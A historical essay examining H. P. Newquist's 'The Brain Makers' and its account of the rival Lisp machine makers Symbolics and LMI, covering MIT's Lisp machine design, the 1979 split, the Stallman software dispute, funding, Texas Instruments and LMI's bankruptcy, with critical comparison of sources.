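# H. P. Newquist's account of Symbolics and Lisp Machines Inc. in "The Brain Makers"

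## The book, its author and the machine at the centre of the story

*The Brain Makers: Genius, Ego and Greed in the Quest for Machines that Think* (1994) is a history of artificial intelligence by Harvey P. Newquist, an American business journalist. The early part runs from Charles Babbage and Alan Turing to the universities that took up AI research in the 1950s, but the book is mainly about the 1980s, when many new companies tried to sell the results of that research. Two of them were Symbolics and Lisp Machines Inc. (LMI), rival firms that came out of MIT's Artificial Intelligence Laboratory. Both sold Lisp machines, single-user computers with processors and operating systems designed to run Lisp, the main programming language of American AI research at the time. LMI filed for bankruptcy in 1987 and Symbolics in 1993.

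Newquist reported on this business at the time. He says in *Artificial Intelligence*, a page on his website, that he founded and published a newsletter called *AI Trends* and wrote columns for the trade papers *Computerworld* and *AI Expert*. He also wrote the newsletter's annual industry reports. *Symbolics, Inc*, by Graylin, Kjolaas and colleagues, quotes the 1988 report, in which he warned AI companies that they had to serve corporate computing departments to survive. LMI had already failed by then, but Symbolics lasted another five years, so he had formed at least part of his critical view of the industry before Symbolics failed.

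Sams Publishing of Indianapolis released the book in the spring of 1994, at 488 pages and $24.95. In the online discussion thread *"The Brain Makers", by HP Newquist*, John Nagle (1994) called it a fun read in which all the major players appear and are "generally, trashed". Another reader in the thread, Jorn Barger, summarised the book as a timeline and remarked that, given its emphasis, it might be called "The Great LISP-Machine Bubble". Eleven of his entries name Symbolics or LMI. Ten of those are about money or people (foundings, firings, deals, bankruptcies), and the other is about a programmer who saves Symbolics by getting its prototypes to work. Barger chose the entries, so they are only a rough guide to what Newquist included.

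The Relayer Group issued a later edition of *The Brain Makers* as an e-book in 2018, with a new subtitle, *The History of Artificial Intelligence*, and a description that extends the story to AI's return in 2015. It is listed at 861 pages, but e-book page counts depend on the format, so it's hard to tell from that how much Newquist added. Page references in older works will fit only the 1994 printing.

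### Two criticisms of the book

Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, reviewed the book for *AI Magazine* in *The Great 1980s AI Bubble* (1994). He found the descriptions of people and events good, if glib, and the technical explanations "ranging from poor to inane". It took him a quarter of the book to recognise "a journalist with an attitude". Moravec described that attitude as the belief that technical detail is for laboratory geeks, while real people skim the executive summary and then spend their time on the financials. He complained that Newquist sneers at academics and fawns over executives from the best business schools, with more sneering than fawning because most of the people in the first AI companies were researchers.

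Moravec also listed omissions. The book covers Stanford through the companies that Edward Feigenbaum founded there and hardly mentions John McCarthy's laboratory, which Moravec believed sparked a robotics boom five years before the AI boom. Newquist dismisses Allen Newell's work on reasoning programs at Carnegie Mellon, which nobody was marketing. Moravec was himself a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon, so he had some stake in these complaints. But he didn't dispute the business history, and he called the book "pretty interesting" within its one-sided scope. He went further than the subtitle in criticizing the founders, arguing that naivety and dilettantism deserved equal billing because most of them were as unprepared for business as Newquist was for technology.

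Eve Phillips, an MIT engineering student, had a different complaint in her thesis on AI startups, *If It Works, It's Not AI*. Phillips (1999) called the book thorough and praised its close look at personalities, but thought Newquist did not analyse very deeply why things happened as they did. The jacket text, which Newquist reprints on his page for the book, fits her description. It says "man is the real story" and presents AI as a haven where people thrown out by the rest of the computer business worked beside "post-pubescent geniuses".

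A slant like this matters more for Symbolics and LMI than for most companies, because people from laboratories founded both firms and filled most of the important jobs. A writer who thinks researchers are hopeless at business will find support throughout their history. He may blame a late machine on undisciplined engineers when the design was also hard, and he may give more space to a boardroom fight than to the falling price of another company's processor. The slant affects how he explains motives and how much he blames management, but it doesn't make his dates or sums of money wrong. Readers can also be too suspicious of Newquist. He evidently did write about causes outside management, since Barger's timeline has entries for a saturated market in 1987 and for personal-computer chips catching up with Lisp machines in 1988.

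### Tracing claims back to Newquist

Phillips is also the best source for what Newquist says about the two companies, since she relied heavily on his book for data and cited it in her notes. In her pages on LMI, seven notes cite Newquist with page numbers, ranging from 223 to 347, and they cover most of the company's life, from its first sales to what became of its remains. Seven notes in her pages on Symbolics also cite him, but none gives a page number. Several of these come at the end of a paragraph that contains many separate facts. It's reasonable to infer that such a paragraph comes from *The Brain Makers*, but it is harder to tell which sentences do, or whether Phillips added something she had heard elsewhere.

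She also heard a good deal from other sources. Eight more notes on Symbolics cite an interview with Tom Knight, the MIT engineer who designed the Lisp machine's processor and sided with Symbolics in the split. Her supervisor, Patrick Winston, directed the AI Lab when the companies were starting. She also thanks Newquist for his help.

The paper by Graylin and colleagues is also entangled with the other sources. They wrote it for an MIT course in the autumn of 1998 and interviewed Newquist as well as former Symbolics people, among them Russell Noftsker, who had run the company, and the engineer David Moon. Newquist called Symbolics "the preeminent AI company", whereas Noftsker told them that it had always been a workstation company and never an AI company. The interviews are the valuable part of the paper, which is less reliable on technical and historical detail. For example, it dates Lisp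 to the early 1950s, but McCarthy created it in 1958. Phillips cites the paper for her Symbolics revenue figures and some of her technical description. So when Newquist, Phillips and the paper agree, that is weaker evidence than agreement among three independent sources would be.

For *Free as in Freedom*, his biography of the MIT programmer Richard Stallman, Sam Williams (2002) asked Stallman about two episodes from *The Brain Makers*, a warning to Stallman from MIT's administration and a violent threat by e-mail against Symbolics. Stallman denied that anyone had threatened him and said he had no memory of the e-mail. Newquist may still be right, but some of his most vivid material rests on disputed testimony.

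### Why MIT built a Lisp machine

Lisp is short for "list processing". The language stores data as lists, which can grow and shrink while a program is running. It stores programs in the same form, so one program can write another and then run it. This suited AI researchers, who often didn't know in advance what shape their data would take, but it required a lot of memory.

In the 1970s most serious Lisp work ran on the PDP-10, a large computer from Digital Equipment Corporation that many people shared at once. Such time-sharing relies on most users being idle most of the time. While one person thinks, the system can move that person's program from main memory to disk and give the processor to somebody else. The MIT group explained in *LISP Machine Progress Report* (1977) why this no longer worked for them. Their programs, such as advanced editors and the algebra system MACSYMA, had become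 very large and interactive. The system could not swap them in and out fast enough to keep up with people typing, and it spent much of its time moving data in and out of memory, which is known as thrashing. The price of computers rose faster than their size, and users of larger ones still competed for memory.

Richard Greenblatt, the lab's leading programmer and later the founder of LMI, had set out the alternative in a working paper of November 1974, *The LISP Machine* (Greenblatt, 1974). He wanted to give each user a whole processor for about $70,000, and he wanted a computer that "runs the same speed at 3pm as 3am". He credited Peter Deutsch of Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto with the only published proposal he knew of for a single-user Lisp computer. The processors in the MIT version were so noisy that the group kept them in a machine room. Users sat at a screen and keyboard in an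 office, and the system assigned them a free processor at login.

The PDP-10 also put a hard limit on the size of a program. Its addresses were 18 bits long, so a program could refer to at most 2¹⁸ = 262,144 words of memory. Each word held 36 bits, so the limit was about 1.2 megabytes. Graylin and colleagues give it as 256 kilobytes, which would be correct only if each word were one byte. Phillips's figure of 1 megabyte is about right. Programmers could not easily get round the limit because it was tied to the way Lisp stored lists. A list is a chain of nodes, and each node holds two addresses, one for an element and one for the next node. Two 18-bit addresses exactly fill a 36-bit word. Longer addresses would have required two words for every node and, as Knight pointed out, drastic changes to the software that ran and compiled Lisp. The group expected future programs to be five or ten times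 the size of the PDP-10's whole address space.

The Lisp machine had 24-bit addresses, which reach 16,777,216 words, 64 times as many as the PDP-10's. Its words were 32 bits long. Besides the address, each word had five bits for a type tag and two that could mark the next element of a list as being in the next word of memory, which saved space by making a second address unnecessary. The list (3 2 1) fills three words, or 108 bits, on the PDP-10. On the Lisp machine it would fill six words, or 192 bits, in the ordinary form, which used two words per node, but only three words, or 96 bits, in the compressed form. If a program later changed the list so that it no longer ran in sequence, the machine switched back to the ordinary form without the programmer having to know.

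The type tag recorded which of up to 32 kinds of thing a word held, such as a small integer, a symbol or a list. PDP-10 Lisp had to determine an object's type from its location in memory, so each page could hold only one type. With tags, the machine could check types as it ran each operation. When adding two numbers, it could convert between kinds of number automatically, without the programmer having to declare the types beforehand. If one of the two values was a list, the machine could report the error immediately.

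Graylin and colleagues write that such features "effectively implement Lisp in hardware", but much of the work of running Lisp was done by microcode, a layer of very small instructions inside the processor that carry out the larger instructions a compiler produces. The CADR was the second-generation machine whose design both companies licensed. Its designers, Knight, Moon and colleagues (1979), describe it more cautiously in *CADR* as a general-purpose processor. They deliberately avoided very specialised features and wired in no critical part of the Lisp design. The circuits gave the microcode fast ways to pick a few bits out of a word and to jump to a different routine depending on their value, which is what checking a tag requires. They also kept the top of the stack, where a running program holds its working values, in fast internal memory. Because the microcode could be rewritten, the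 group could change how the machine ran Lisp without rebuilding it.

Tags also helped with garbage collection. Lisp programs constantly create lists and then stop using them, and the programmer doesn't say when a list is no longer needed. The garbage collector finds memory that nothing refers to any more and makes it available again. To do this it has to follow every address in memory, so it must be able to tell an address from a plain number, and the tag on every word shows which it is. Greenblatt also planned for the collector to leave a forwarding address in a list's old location when it moved the list. The processor would follow that address automatically, so the program could continue before the system had corrected every reference to the list.

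### The factorial example

Lisp programs took up less room on the new machine as well. Knight (1979), in *Implementation of a list processing machine*, his master's thesis, compared the two computers on one short program, and Graylin and colleagues reproduce the result. The program computes the factorial of a number by calling itself:

factorial(1) = 1, and factorial(n) = n × factorial(n − 1)

Given 4, the factorial program returns 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24. Compiled for the PDP-10, it took 16 instructions of 36 bits each, or 576 bits. On the CADR it took 10 instructions of 16 bits each, or 160 bits. The PDP-10 version was 3.6 times as large, with 1.6 times as many instructions, each 2.25 times as long. The CADR used fewer instructions because each was closer to what a Lisp program has to do, but their shorter length accounted for more of the saving. In 1974 Greenblatt had aimed to make compiled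 programs in general smaller by a factor of nearly 3, so the group beat his target on this example.

One small program that the designer chose is weak evidence about Lisp programs in general. The comparison also measures space, not speed, and omits the microcode that executes each CADR instruction. But the PDP-10 was short of space. A program whose code shrinks by anything like that factor leaves much more main memory for its data, and the processor waits for the disk less often.

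Barger's timeline credits Greenblatt with creating the first Lisp machine, CONS, in 1976, and Moravec also calls him the inventor. The MIT papers give Knight part of the credit. Greenblatt started the project and worked out how Lisp should run on the machine, but his own paper refers readers to Knight for the processor, and the 1977 report names Knight as its designer. Phillips dates a working prototype to 1974, based on Knight's memory twenty-five years later. That is probably too early, since Greenblatt was still estimating in November of that year how many chips the processor would need. When the machine became a business, Greenblatt headed LMI and Knight was with its rival, Symbolics.

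## How one MIT group became two rival companies

By the end of the 1970s the AI Lab was manufacturing computers on a small scale. In the Computer History Museum's *Oral History of Richard Greenblatt* (2005), Greenblatt recalled that his group built about 35 CADRs and offered one to any MIT research project with $50,000 to spend. Stanford, Carnegie Mellon and Xerox's research centre also wanted them, but Knight told Phillips that MIT was not going to make computers for other laboratories. Someone would have to start a company to supply them.

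Russell Noftsker offered to help. He had been the lab's administrator until 1973, when he left for California and went into manufacturing. *Hackers* (Levy, 2010), first published in 1984, tells the story from interviews with both sides. Its title refers to devoted, inventive programmers, not people who break into computers. Levy writes that most of the group disliked Noftsker at first, and that Greenblatt, who got on with him better than anyone, asked them to give him a chance.

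### The meeting of February 1979

Noftsker met the Lisp machine group at MIT in February 1979. Greenblatt wanted to bootstrap the company by taking an order, building the machine and putting part of the money back into the business. He didn't want much venture capital, which investors provide in return for part ownership, and he hoped everybody could stay affiliated with the lab. He also wanted enough power to keep the company that way. According to Levy, Noftsker asked each member of the technical group whether they would join a firm on Greenblatt's terms, and all refused.

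They thought a hardware manufacturer needed outside capital, and they doubted that Greenblatt could run one. Knight pointed to Systems Concepts, a San Francisco firm that former MIT hackers had kept free of outside investors. After more than ten years it was still small and had little influence. Noftsker said that Greenblatt berated people, and that the group begged him to accept an equal share of authority under professional managers. Dan Weinreb, a programmer who also helped found Symbolics, gives the same two objections. All three men were on the Symbolics side, but Greenblatt's version doesn't contradict them on the main point. He told the Computer History Museum that he wanted to bootstrap and they didn't, that there were other differences, and that he had lost confidence in Noftsker.

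In *User:Russell Noftsker*, a 2007 Wikipedia user page, Noftsker writes that Greenblatt insisted on control and the biggest stake. Noftsker says the plan was for the founders to buy parts with customers' 50% deposits and go without pay until customers had paid in full. The circulating copy of the page has its passages out of order, so it's a better guide to how Noftsker saw the quarrel than to exact dates and sums.

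Greenblatt remembered customers who were willing to pay $80,000 in advance. Suppose a machine cost $50,000 to build, the price MIT charged its own research groups. Full payment in advance would leave $30,000 for wages, rent and new designs before the machine shipped, so the company could bootstrap itself, though slowly. A 50% deposit would bring in only $40,000, which is $10,000 less than the cost of building the machine, and the founders would have to defer their own pay.

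The group agreed to give Greenblatt a year to start a company his own way. Levy writes that they waited somewhat less than a year before forming Symbolics. Noftsker says it was incorporated on 9 April 1980, about fourteen months after the meeting. But he also says that he and Jack Holloway, another engineer from the lab, sketched a business plan in December 1979 because Greenblatt seemed to be making no progress. If both dates are right, they planned the company before the year was up and incorporated it after.

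Stallman (1983), in *The Road to GNU*, describes the same events as a "businesslike stab in the back" and does not mention the one-year grace period. Weinreb, in *Rebuttal to Stallman's Story About The Formation of Symbolics and LMI*, answers that there was no backstabbing. Stallman's charge is hard to support if Greenblatt had known since the meeting that nobody there would join on his terms. Greenblatt could still fairly complain that the others began preparing to compete with him before the year was up.

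### How the two companies raised their first money

LMI started with little money. Greenblatt put in $10,000, mainly to print brochures. He then joined with Stephen Wyle, a manager at his father's firm, Wyle Laboratories, and Wyle's father contributed about $100,000. Phillips names a third founder, Alexander Jacobson, a consultant from the AI company Inference who was working with the computer manufacturer Control Data. Jacobson took a seat on the board. Other histories credit him with getting the company started and bringing in orders from Control Data. Such orders would have mattered a great deal because LMI relied on payment in advance. Greenblatt, however, mentions neither Jacobson nor Control Data when he describes the company's start.

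Wyle became chief executive and Greenblatt chief technical officer. Greenblatt had demanded control in 1979, but evidently that didn't have to include the top job, at least once he had a partner he trusted. Phillips dates LMI's founding to 1980, while other accounts give 1979, which fits Levy's order of events, in which Greenblatt had already found backers when the others formed Symbolics. But the company can't have made much progress by December 1979 if Noftsker thought Greenblatt was getting nowhere.

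Noftsker founded Symbolics with Robert Adams. Phillips, probably drawing on Newquist, reports that they raised $250,000 from friends and family, then $1.5 million from East Coast venture capitalists, and another $500,000 from General Instruments in early 1982. The total, $2.25 million, is about twenty times the $110,000 that Greenblatt remembered from LMI's start. Noftsker confirms the $1.5 million and dates it to June 1981. He says the company had by then raised or borrowed nearly $500,000, some of it from a bank, so the $250,000 may be only the first part of the early money.

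Phillips also calls Adams a lawyer, which seems to be a mistake. Noftsker describes Adams as a founder of a minicomputer company and names Andrew Egendorf as Symbolics' lawyer, and Greenblatt remembered Adams from the computer maker SDS. It's unclear whether Newquist or Phillips made the error. Noftsker directly corrects Newquist's claim that he was working on the SR-71 Blackbird spy plane in 1965. He was on an air-defence project then, and he thinks Newquist confused this job with consulting he did in the 1970s at the factory that made the plane's engines.

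According to Noftsker, two venture capital firms would not invest in Symbolics while Adams was in charge, so Noftsker took over as president in the spring of 1981. Greenblatt had wanted to avoid this sort of investor influence, but LMI later took venture capital as well, and he told the Computer History Museum that he then gradually lost control of the company.

### The quarrel over software

At first MIT and both companies ran the same software. Symbolics had moved the CADR's circuits onto printed boards but kept their logic, and Greenblatt recalled that a disk pack from one company's machine would work in the other's. Any improvement one group wrote was therefore useful to all three.

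According to *Free as in Freedom (2.0)*, an edition of Williams's biography that Stallman revised, the MIT licence required each company to give MIT its changes to the system, but not to let MIT pass them on. Through 1981 both companies allowed MIT to do so anyway, under a gentleman's agreement. Symbolics ended the agreement on 16 March 1982. MIT's researchers could still run the Symbolics version, but MIT could no longer put Symbolics' improvements into its own version, which LMI also used.

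Weinreb and Stallman agree on most of these facts. Weinreb points out that LMI had signed the same licence and that its changes were also proprietary, and he asks why Symbolics should have given its software to a competitor for free. Stallman saw an ultimatum that would force a neutral laboratory to take sides and leave LMI, the smaller company, unable to keep up. Weinreb has the stronger legal argument, but Stallman may well be right about Symbolics's motive, since LMI had fewer programmers and gained more from sharing.

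Stallman maintained MIT's version of the system, and for most of 1982 and nearly all of 1983 he worked to match whatever Symbolics added. In 1983 he said that he usually waited for Symbolics to design a feature, then read the documentation and wrote something mostly compatible. He compared this to riding close behind another cyclist, which takes less effort than leading. If he had designed features first, Symbolics could have copied them and spent its time on others, or made its own versions incompatible. LMI took his work from the MIT system.

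Noftsker told Levy that this was "theft of trade secrets". Weinreb says that people at Symbolics caught Stallman reading their code several times. The revised biography largely concedes that he read it. At first he studied the source code that Symbolics supplied to MIT, and after he stopped reading it for major features he still consulted it for small bug fixes. But Williams wrote in his first edition that the licence let Stallman review the code, though not copy it, so the dispute was over whether he had copied it.

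Symbolics installed a program on Stallman's terminal to watch him and complained to MIT around the start of 1983. According to the revised biography, the company could show only a dozen similar passages, Stallman proved that they dated from before the two systems separated, and the lab approved his work. Newquist wrote that the administration warned Stallman to "stay away" from the project. It's hard to tell which account is right without MIT's record of the complaint. But Stallman continued until the end of 1983, so if MIT did warn him, it doesn't seem to have enforced the warning.

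Newquist's sources for this period seem to have included many people from Symbolics. He told Williams that several of its executives had confirmed the story of Stallman's threatening e-mail, and he wrote that nobody there took the threat very seriously. Stallman did not remember the e-mail but admitted he had had violent fantasies about the company. The revised biography leaves out both the e-mail and the warning, so its readers get Stallman's side without Newquist's.

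People also disagree about how much Stallman achieved. Levy writes that he matched the work of more than a dozen first-rate programmers, and quotes Bill Gosper, who worked for Symbolics, as amazed that one man could do it alone. Weinreb says that Stallman copied small improvements, such as an editor command or a utility, and that these were a very small fraction of the company's software development. *On the Origin of Emacs in 1976* quotes a 2007 comment on Weinreb's account by David Moon, another Symbolics founder: "All true, so far as I can remember." Levy and Weinreb may both be right, because Stallman was keeping up with Symbolics' changes to the old system, while the company had also been working on a new machine, the 3600, since it opened.

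### How many people left the lab

Stallman's more serious accusation was that Symbolics had destroyed the AI Lab by hiring its programmers. He wrote this in 1983, and Peter Salus's *The Daemon, the GNU and the Penguin*, Ch. 8, quotes him repeating it long afterwards. Levy describes the decline in much the same way, but his account is not independent of Stallman's, since *The End of Elder Days*, a short history of hacker culture, identifies Stallman as one of his prime informants.

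The numbers vary mostly because people were counting different things:

| Source | Number | Who it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Phillips | 14 | Lab hackers who joined Symbolics after it raised $250,000 |
| Newquist, cited by Williams | 14 | Lab staff working for Symbolics as part-time consultants by the end of 1980 |
| Noftsker | 12 | Founders who were affiliates or alumni of the lab |
| Weinreb | 4 full-time, 1 half-time | Founders who came directly from the lab |

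Phillips and Williams both probably took the figure of fourteen from Newquist, so neither confirms the other. Williams describes the fourteen as consultants who still had jobs at the lab, so the figure doesn't show that fourteen people left in 1980. According to the revised biography, the hackers kept contributing to the MIT system at first and stopped working at MIT altogether in 1982.

Weinreb's figure is low for a different reason. He supports it with a list of twenty founders and their previous employers. The five from the lab are Knight, Holloway, Howard Cannon, Mike McMahon and Moon, who was there half-time. Four more founders came from other parts of MIT. Weinreb and Bruce Edwards had worked at the lab but had already left for other jobs. The list is good evidence about the founding, but it doesn't cover anyone Symbolics hired later.

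Knight told Phillips that in 1980 about fifteen to twenty people from MIT were spending most of their time on the Lisp machine. Weinreb's five would be between a quarter and a third of that group. The nine founders who came from MIT would be between 45% and 60%, if all of them had been working on the machine, and fourteen would be at least 70%. Greenblatt, who had no reason to flatter Symbolics, said that most of the original team went there. That suggests Weinreb's count understates the loss, even if it's correct for the people it covers.

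Weinreb also argues that the same people would have left the lab if there had been only one company. That's plausible for a company run his way, but Greenblatt had planned for people to divide their time between LMI and the lab. According to Levy and Stallman, some did so until Symbolics complained of a conflict of interest, which forced them to resign from MIT.

Even so, the professors, students and other researchers stayed, by Stallman's own account, so "emptied the lab" is too strong. The lab lost the people who kept its computers and software working, and he says its PDP-10 broke down in February 1982 and nobody repaired it.

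### Whether the rivalry affected sales

Weinreb says that Symbolics rarely competed with LMI for sales and that Stallman's work never made any difference to Symbolics. LMI's size supports his account, since Phillips, citing Newquist, reports that LMI had sold only 23 machines by the end of 1983. If Symbolics had won all of those orders, it would have gained about $2.3 million over several years, at the first-year price of $100,000 per machine.

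Still, Symbolics' managers acted as if LMI were a threat. They stopped sharing software, watched Stallman's terminal and took their complaint to MIT. Stallman says LMI charged much less for its machines, which might have held down Symbolics' prices even where LMI lost the sale, but there isn't enough evidence to show that it did. The quarrel probably mattered more to LMI, which had fewer programmers and depended on the MIT system that Stallman kept up to date. It also made work for users, who had to cope with two incompatible versions of the software.

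Symbolics won MIT as a customer and had delivered many of its new machines there by late 1983. The machines were too different from the CADR to run Stallman's version of the system, so as researchers switched to them, he lost the people who tested his work. He resigned from MIT in January 1984 to write GNU, a free replacement for the Unix operating system.

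## How the companies made and sold their machines

Both companies started by selling the CADR, the computer they had licensed from MIT, and hoped the sales would help pay for a better one. Phillips reports that the Symbolics team began work on the 3600 on its first day. Meanwhile the company sold the LM-2, which Computer History Wiki's *Symbolics* describes as an interim product. In a technical summary of its products, Symbolics (1985) dates the LM-2, a repackaged CADR, to 1981. The MIT licence saved each company the time and expense of designing a first product, but it left them selling almost the same machine.

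### Who bought a $100,000 computer

Most buyers wanted a Lisp machine for writing software. Weinreb says that Symbolics aimed first at the AI Lab and then at similar places, such as universities and corporate research laboratories. It also hoped to reach people who would only run programs written by others. In *The Great 1980s AI Bubble*, Moravec also lists other AI companies and their clients as buyers. The AI companies mostly sold expert systems, programs that apply rules obtained from specialists to imitate their decisions.

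Many of these customers relied on outside money. Investors funded the AI companies, and DARPA, the US defence research agency, paid for much of the university research. Noftsker thought that many of the machines went to researchers working on Star Wars, the missile-defence programme. Weinreb doubts this but agrees that DARPA grants paid for many of the machines. Sales depended on investors and officials staying enthusiastic about AI, since few buyers had yet earned back the price.

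The companies justified their high prices by saying that the machines saved programmers' time. Noftsker told Graylin and colleagues that a programmer would be ten times as productive on a Symbolics machine as on the alternatives. In *Lisp Machines Come Out of the Lab*, LMI's marketing director, Mache Creeger (1983), wrote that LMI had developed its own circuit-design software in less than two person-years, when traditional methods would have taken an estimated 50 to 100. Both men were selling Lisp machines, and neither figure comes from a controlled comparison.

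The companies needed a large gross margin, the part of the price left after the cost of building the machine. Moon recalled margins of 80% in the computer industry of the time, which would leave $80,000 from a $100,000 sale for wages, selling and research. If a machine cost LMI $50,000 to build, the amount MIT had charged its own projects, the same sale would leave only $50,000.

This brought in little money, going by Newquist's sales figures as Phillips cites them. LMI had sold 23 machines by the end of 1983, about a dozen of which shipped in its first year, and it built every one by hand. (Phillips also says that LMI shipped 25 CADRs before moving to its next model, so the count is uncertain.) The margin on 23 machines would be between $1.15 million and $1.84 million, spread over about three years. Symbolics had raised more than that from investors by early 1982, so it could pay to develop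 a new computer sooner.

### The late 3600

Despite its investors' money, Symbolics missed its planned July 1982 ship date for the 3600 and still had none ready in November. By then Noftsker needed more cash, but the venture capitalists would not provide it until he had a working product. He sent the programmer Howard Cannon to Los Angeles to get three of the machines working. Cannon succeeded and received a Porsche for it. Another employee, Robert Strauss, put up enough money to keep the company going until investors supplied $2.6 million.

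Phillips cites Newquist for this story, and the timeline Jorn Barger posted in Nagle's discussion thread confirms that the book credits Cannon with saving the company. Phillips calls Cannon a teenager, which is hard to believe. Cannon was one of the founders from the AI Lab, and a teenager in late 1982 would have been at most 17 when Symbolics opened in 1980.

The machine was a large improvement on the CADR. According to Symbolics, a program could use about a gigabyte of memory, roughly fifteen times the CADR's limit. The machine ran most simple Lisp instructions in one clock cycle, where other Lisp machines needed two or three. These improvements explain why customers waited for it and why it was hard to finish.

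Cannon had to travel because Symbolics designed its machines in Massachusetts and manufactured them in California. Knight told Phillips that the arrangement worked even better than expected, since each side had clear responsibilities and the designers could work without distraction. Weinreb calls it "a real problem". Graylin and colleagues agree, and say that the company chose California because the manufacturing manager lived there and Noftsker had a home there. Some board members wanted to bring the two halves together, and the dispute made it harder to find new investors. Noftsker also had manufacturing contacts on the West Coast, so convenience wasn't the only reason for the choice. But Symbolics had to fly a programmer across the country to make its prototypes run, so it probably hadn't separated design from manufacturing very well.

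### The 3670 and the share offering

Symbolics had 300 employees by the beginning of 1984, and its venture capitalists thought Noftsker was spending too much. He gave up the chief executive's job in April but remained chairman. John Kulp, who had run research and development, became chief operating officer and began selling the next model, the 3670, before it was ready. Customers who might have bought a 3600 decided to wait, so Symbolics had fewer orders for the machine it could deliver.

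The board, worried about revenue, brought Noftsker back, and Kulp left. Phillips, again citing Newquist, writes that Noftsker shipped 3670s that did not work so the company could record the sales, and had them fixed afterwards. This would have brought revenue forward by some weeks or months but annoyed customers.

The order of events is a little uncertain. Symbolics says it introduced the 3670 in early 1984, so the announcement may have come before Noftsker stepped down in April. If so, Kulp doesn't deserve all the blame for it. Barger's timeline confirms that Newquist describes Kulp's brief tenure, but it doesn't mention the unfinished machines. Weinreb, who worked at Symbolics throughout this period, read Phillips's account and disputed only her count of the people hired from the AI Lab, calling the rest "right on". This supports the story somewhat, though he was commenting on the whole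 account and may not have known how the company booked each sale.

Symbolics sold shares to the public in November 1984. Its new head of sales and marketing, Bruce Gras, had come from the financial firm Shearson. While preparing the offering, Symbolics found out that he was in bankruptcy and removed him. The company kept growing, and by October 1985 it had more than 650 employees and 35 sales offices and had installed over 1,500 systems.

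### LMI and Texas Instruments

LMI turned to Texas Instruments (TI), a large manufacturer, for help. Frank Spitnogle, who had spent 16 years at TI, joined LMI as president and chief operating officer in May 1983, and TI bought a quarter of the company in August. According to Barger's version of Newquist's account, hype about Symbolics' new machine pushed LMI into the deal with TI. Early publicity for the 3600 therefore seems to have hurt LMI much as early selling of the 3670 hurt Symbolics a year later.

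LMI's next machine, the Lambda, was ready for market by September 1983. Its Lisp processor descended from the CADR, but LMI built the rest around the NuBus, which was designed at another MIT laboratory and now supported by TI. A bus carries data between the parts of a computer over shared connections. In most computers of the time, one main processor controlled the bus. The NuBus let different processors take control in turn, so LMI could put a Motorola processor running Unix beside the Lisp processor. Creeger argued that commercial customers needed this because they could not replace all their existing software and hardware at once. LMI also announced versions for two and four users.

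This was a sensible answer to customers' objection, but it left LMI dependent on TI. By the end of 1984, according to the pages of Newquist that Phillips cites, TI had tired of LMI's manufacturing problems and decided to make its own Lisp machines. LMI had little choice but to license its design to TI. TI then won an order for 400 machines from MIT's Laboratory for Computer Science, at prices that neither LMI nor Symbolics could match. The order was for more than seventeen times as many machines as LMI had sold by the end of 1983.

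TI's machine, the Explorer, cost $40,000 when it came out in 1984, according to a trade article reprinted in Horton's *Re: Symbolics stock* (1988). In 1985 TI agreed to sell the computer company Sperry $42 million worth of Explorers over three years. That averages $14 million a year from one customer, while LMI's total sales in 1984 were $10 million. Phillips writes that TI could afford to lose money on Lisp machines. LMI had no other business to cover such losses.

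TI also seems to have remained a supplier to LMI. Its 1987 results included a charge on contract manufacturing after a major customer went bankrupt, and Tech Monitor's *Texas Instruments 1987 net sales declined moderately* presumes that the customer was LMI. If so, LMI was paying TI, a competitor that owned a quarter of LMI's shares, to manufacture for it.

In the summer of 1985 LMI hired Ward MacKenzie, a former group vice president at Digital Equipment Corporation, as chairman and chief executive. The company had grown to 170 people and had not made a profit since 1980. By November MacKenzie had raised $18.1 million, which brought total investment to $40 million. Phillips takes that total from Newquist and the 1984 sales figure from *Business Week*.

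Comparing the $40 million invested in LMI with its 1984 sales of $10 million makes the company look slightly worse than it was, because nearly half of the money arrived after that year. Before MacKenzie's round, investors had put in about $21.9 million, a little over twice the 1984 sales. Phillips also writes that LMI took at least as much venture capital as Symbolics, but elsewhere she gives over $70 million for Symbolics. Both statements can be true only if the Symbolics figure includes money from other sources, such as the public share sale.

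### The market in 1986

Phillips gives the size of the Lisp machine market in 1986 as $200 million. The market shares come from an article by Mary Jo Foley in *Electronic Business*, not from Newquist. Multiplying them out gives these sales:

| Company | Share | Implied sales |
|---|---|---|
| Symbolics | 58% | $116 million |
| LMI | 13% | $26 million |
| Texas Instruments | 12% | $24 million |
| Xerox | 9% | $18 million |
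| Others | 8% | $16 million |

Symbolics' own figures provide a check on the first row. Graylin and colleagues report that the company took in $114.2 million in fiscal 1986, with $101.6 million from products and $12.6 million from services. That total is within 2% of Foley's estimate of $116 million. But if the $200 million covers only machines, Foley's estimate should be compared with product revenue alone, which would make it about 14% too high and Symbolics' share 51%. The periods may also differ, since Foley's article appeared on 1 August and any figure for all of 1986 must have been partly a forecast.

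The product revenue also suggests that Knight underestimated production when he told Phillips that Symbolics built about 1,000 to 2,000 of the 3600s. At an average price of $100,000, product revenue of $101.6 million would mean sales of about 1,000 machines in a single year, and the company had already installed over 1,500 systems by the autumn of 1985, though some were LM-2s.

LMI's $26 million is harder to believe. Sales would have had to grow to 2.6 times their 1984 level while the company was losing ground to Symbolics and TI and heading for bankruptcy. No company accounts are available to test the figure, and Phillips's chart of LMI's revenue isn't an independent check because it partly relies on Foley's article. Phillips also puts the whole market at only $85 million in 1985, and it's doubtful that it more than doubled in a year. More likely, the two estimates counted different things.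 Phillips warns that reputable magazines published very different figures for the AI industry in the same year.

Even if the estimate for LMI is right, the company was less than a quarter of Symbolics' size but had to pay for the same kinds of work, including new processors, system software and a sales force. Symbolics could spread those costs over far more machines. TI could undercut both companies on price.

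### The end of LMI

LMI's best prospect by then may have been software. It had developed PICON, an expert system for controlling industrial processes, and in 1985 it announced marketing agreements with the process-control firms Honeywell and Leeds & Northrup. In the summer of 1986 the PICON team left to start its own company, Gensym. Phillips says LMI could do little about the departure because it was already in the process of filing for bankruptcy, but LMI did not file until 1 April 1987 and was probably too short of money to keep the team. Gensym went public in 1996, and when Phillips wrote in 1999 it had annual revenue of $35 million, more than even the generous estimate for LMI in 1986.

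Three companies bid for what was left of LMI. Tech Monitor, a trade news service, reported in May 1987 that Gigamos, a Montreal firm, had offered $2.75 million, Data General $1.5 million and Symbolics $900,000. Data General had already hired MacKenzie. TI, a shareholder, objected to the conditions attached to the bids. Tech Monitor later reported that Gigamos had raised its offer to $3.25 million and won. The price, which included money that customers still owed LMI, was about 8% of what investors had put into the company.

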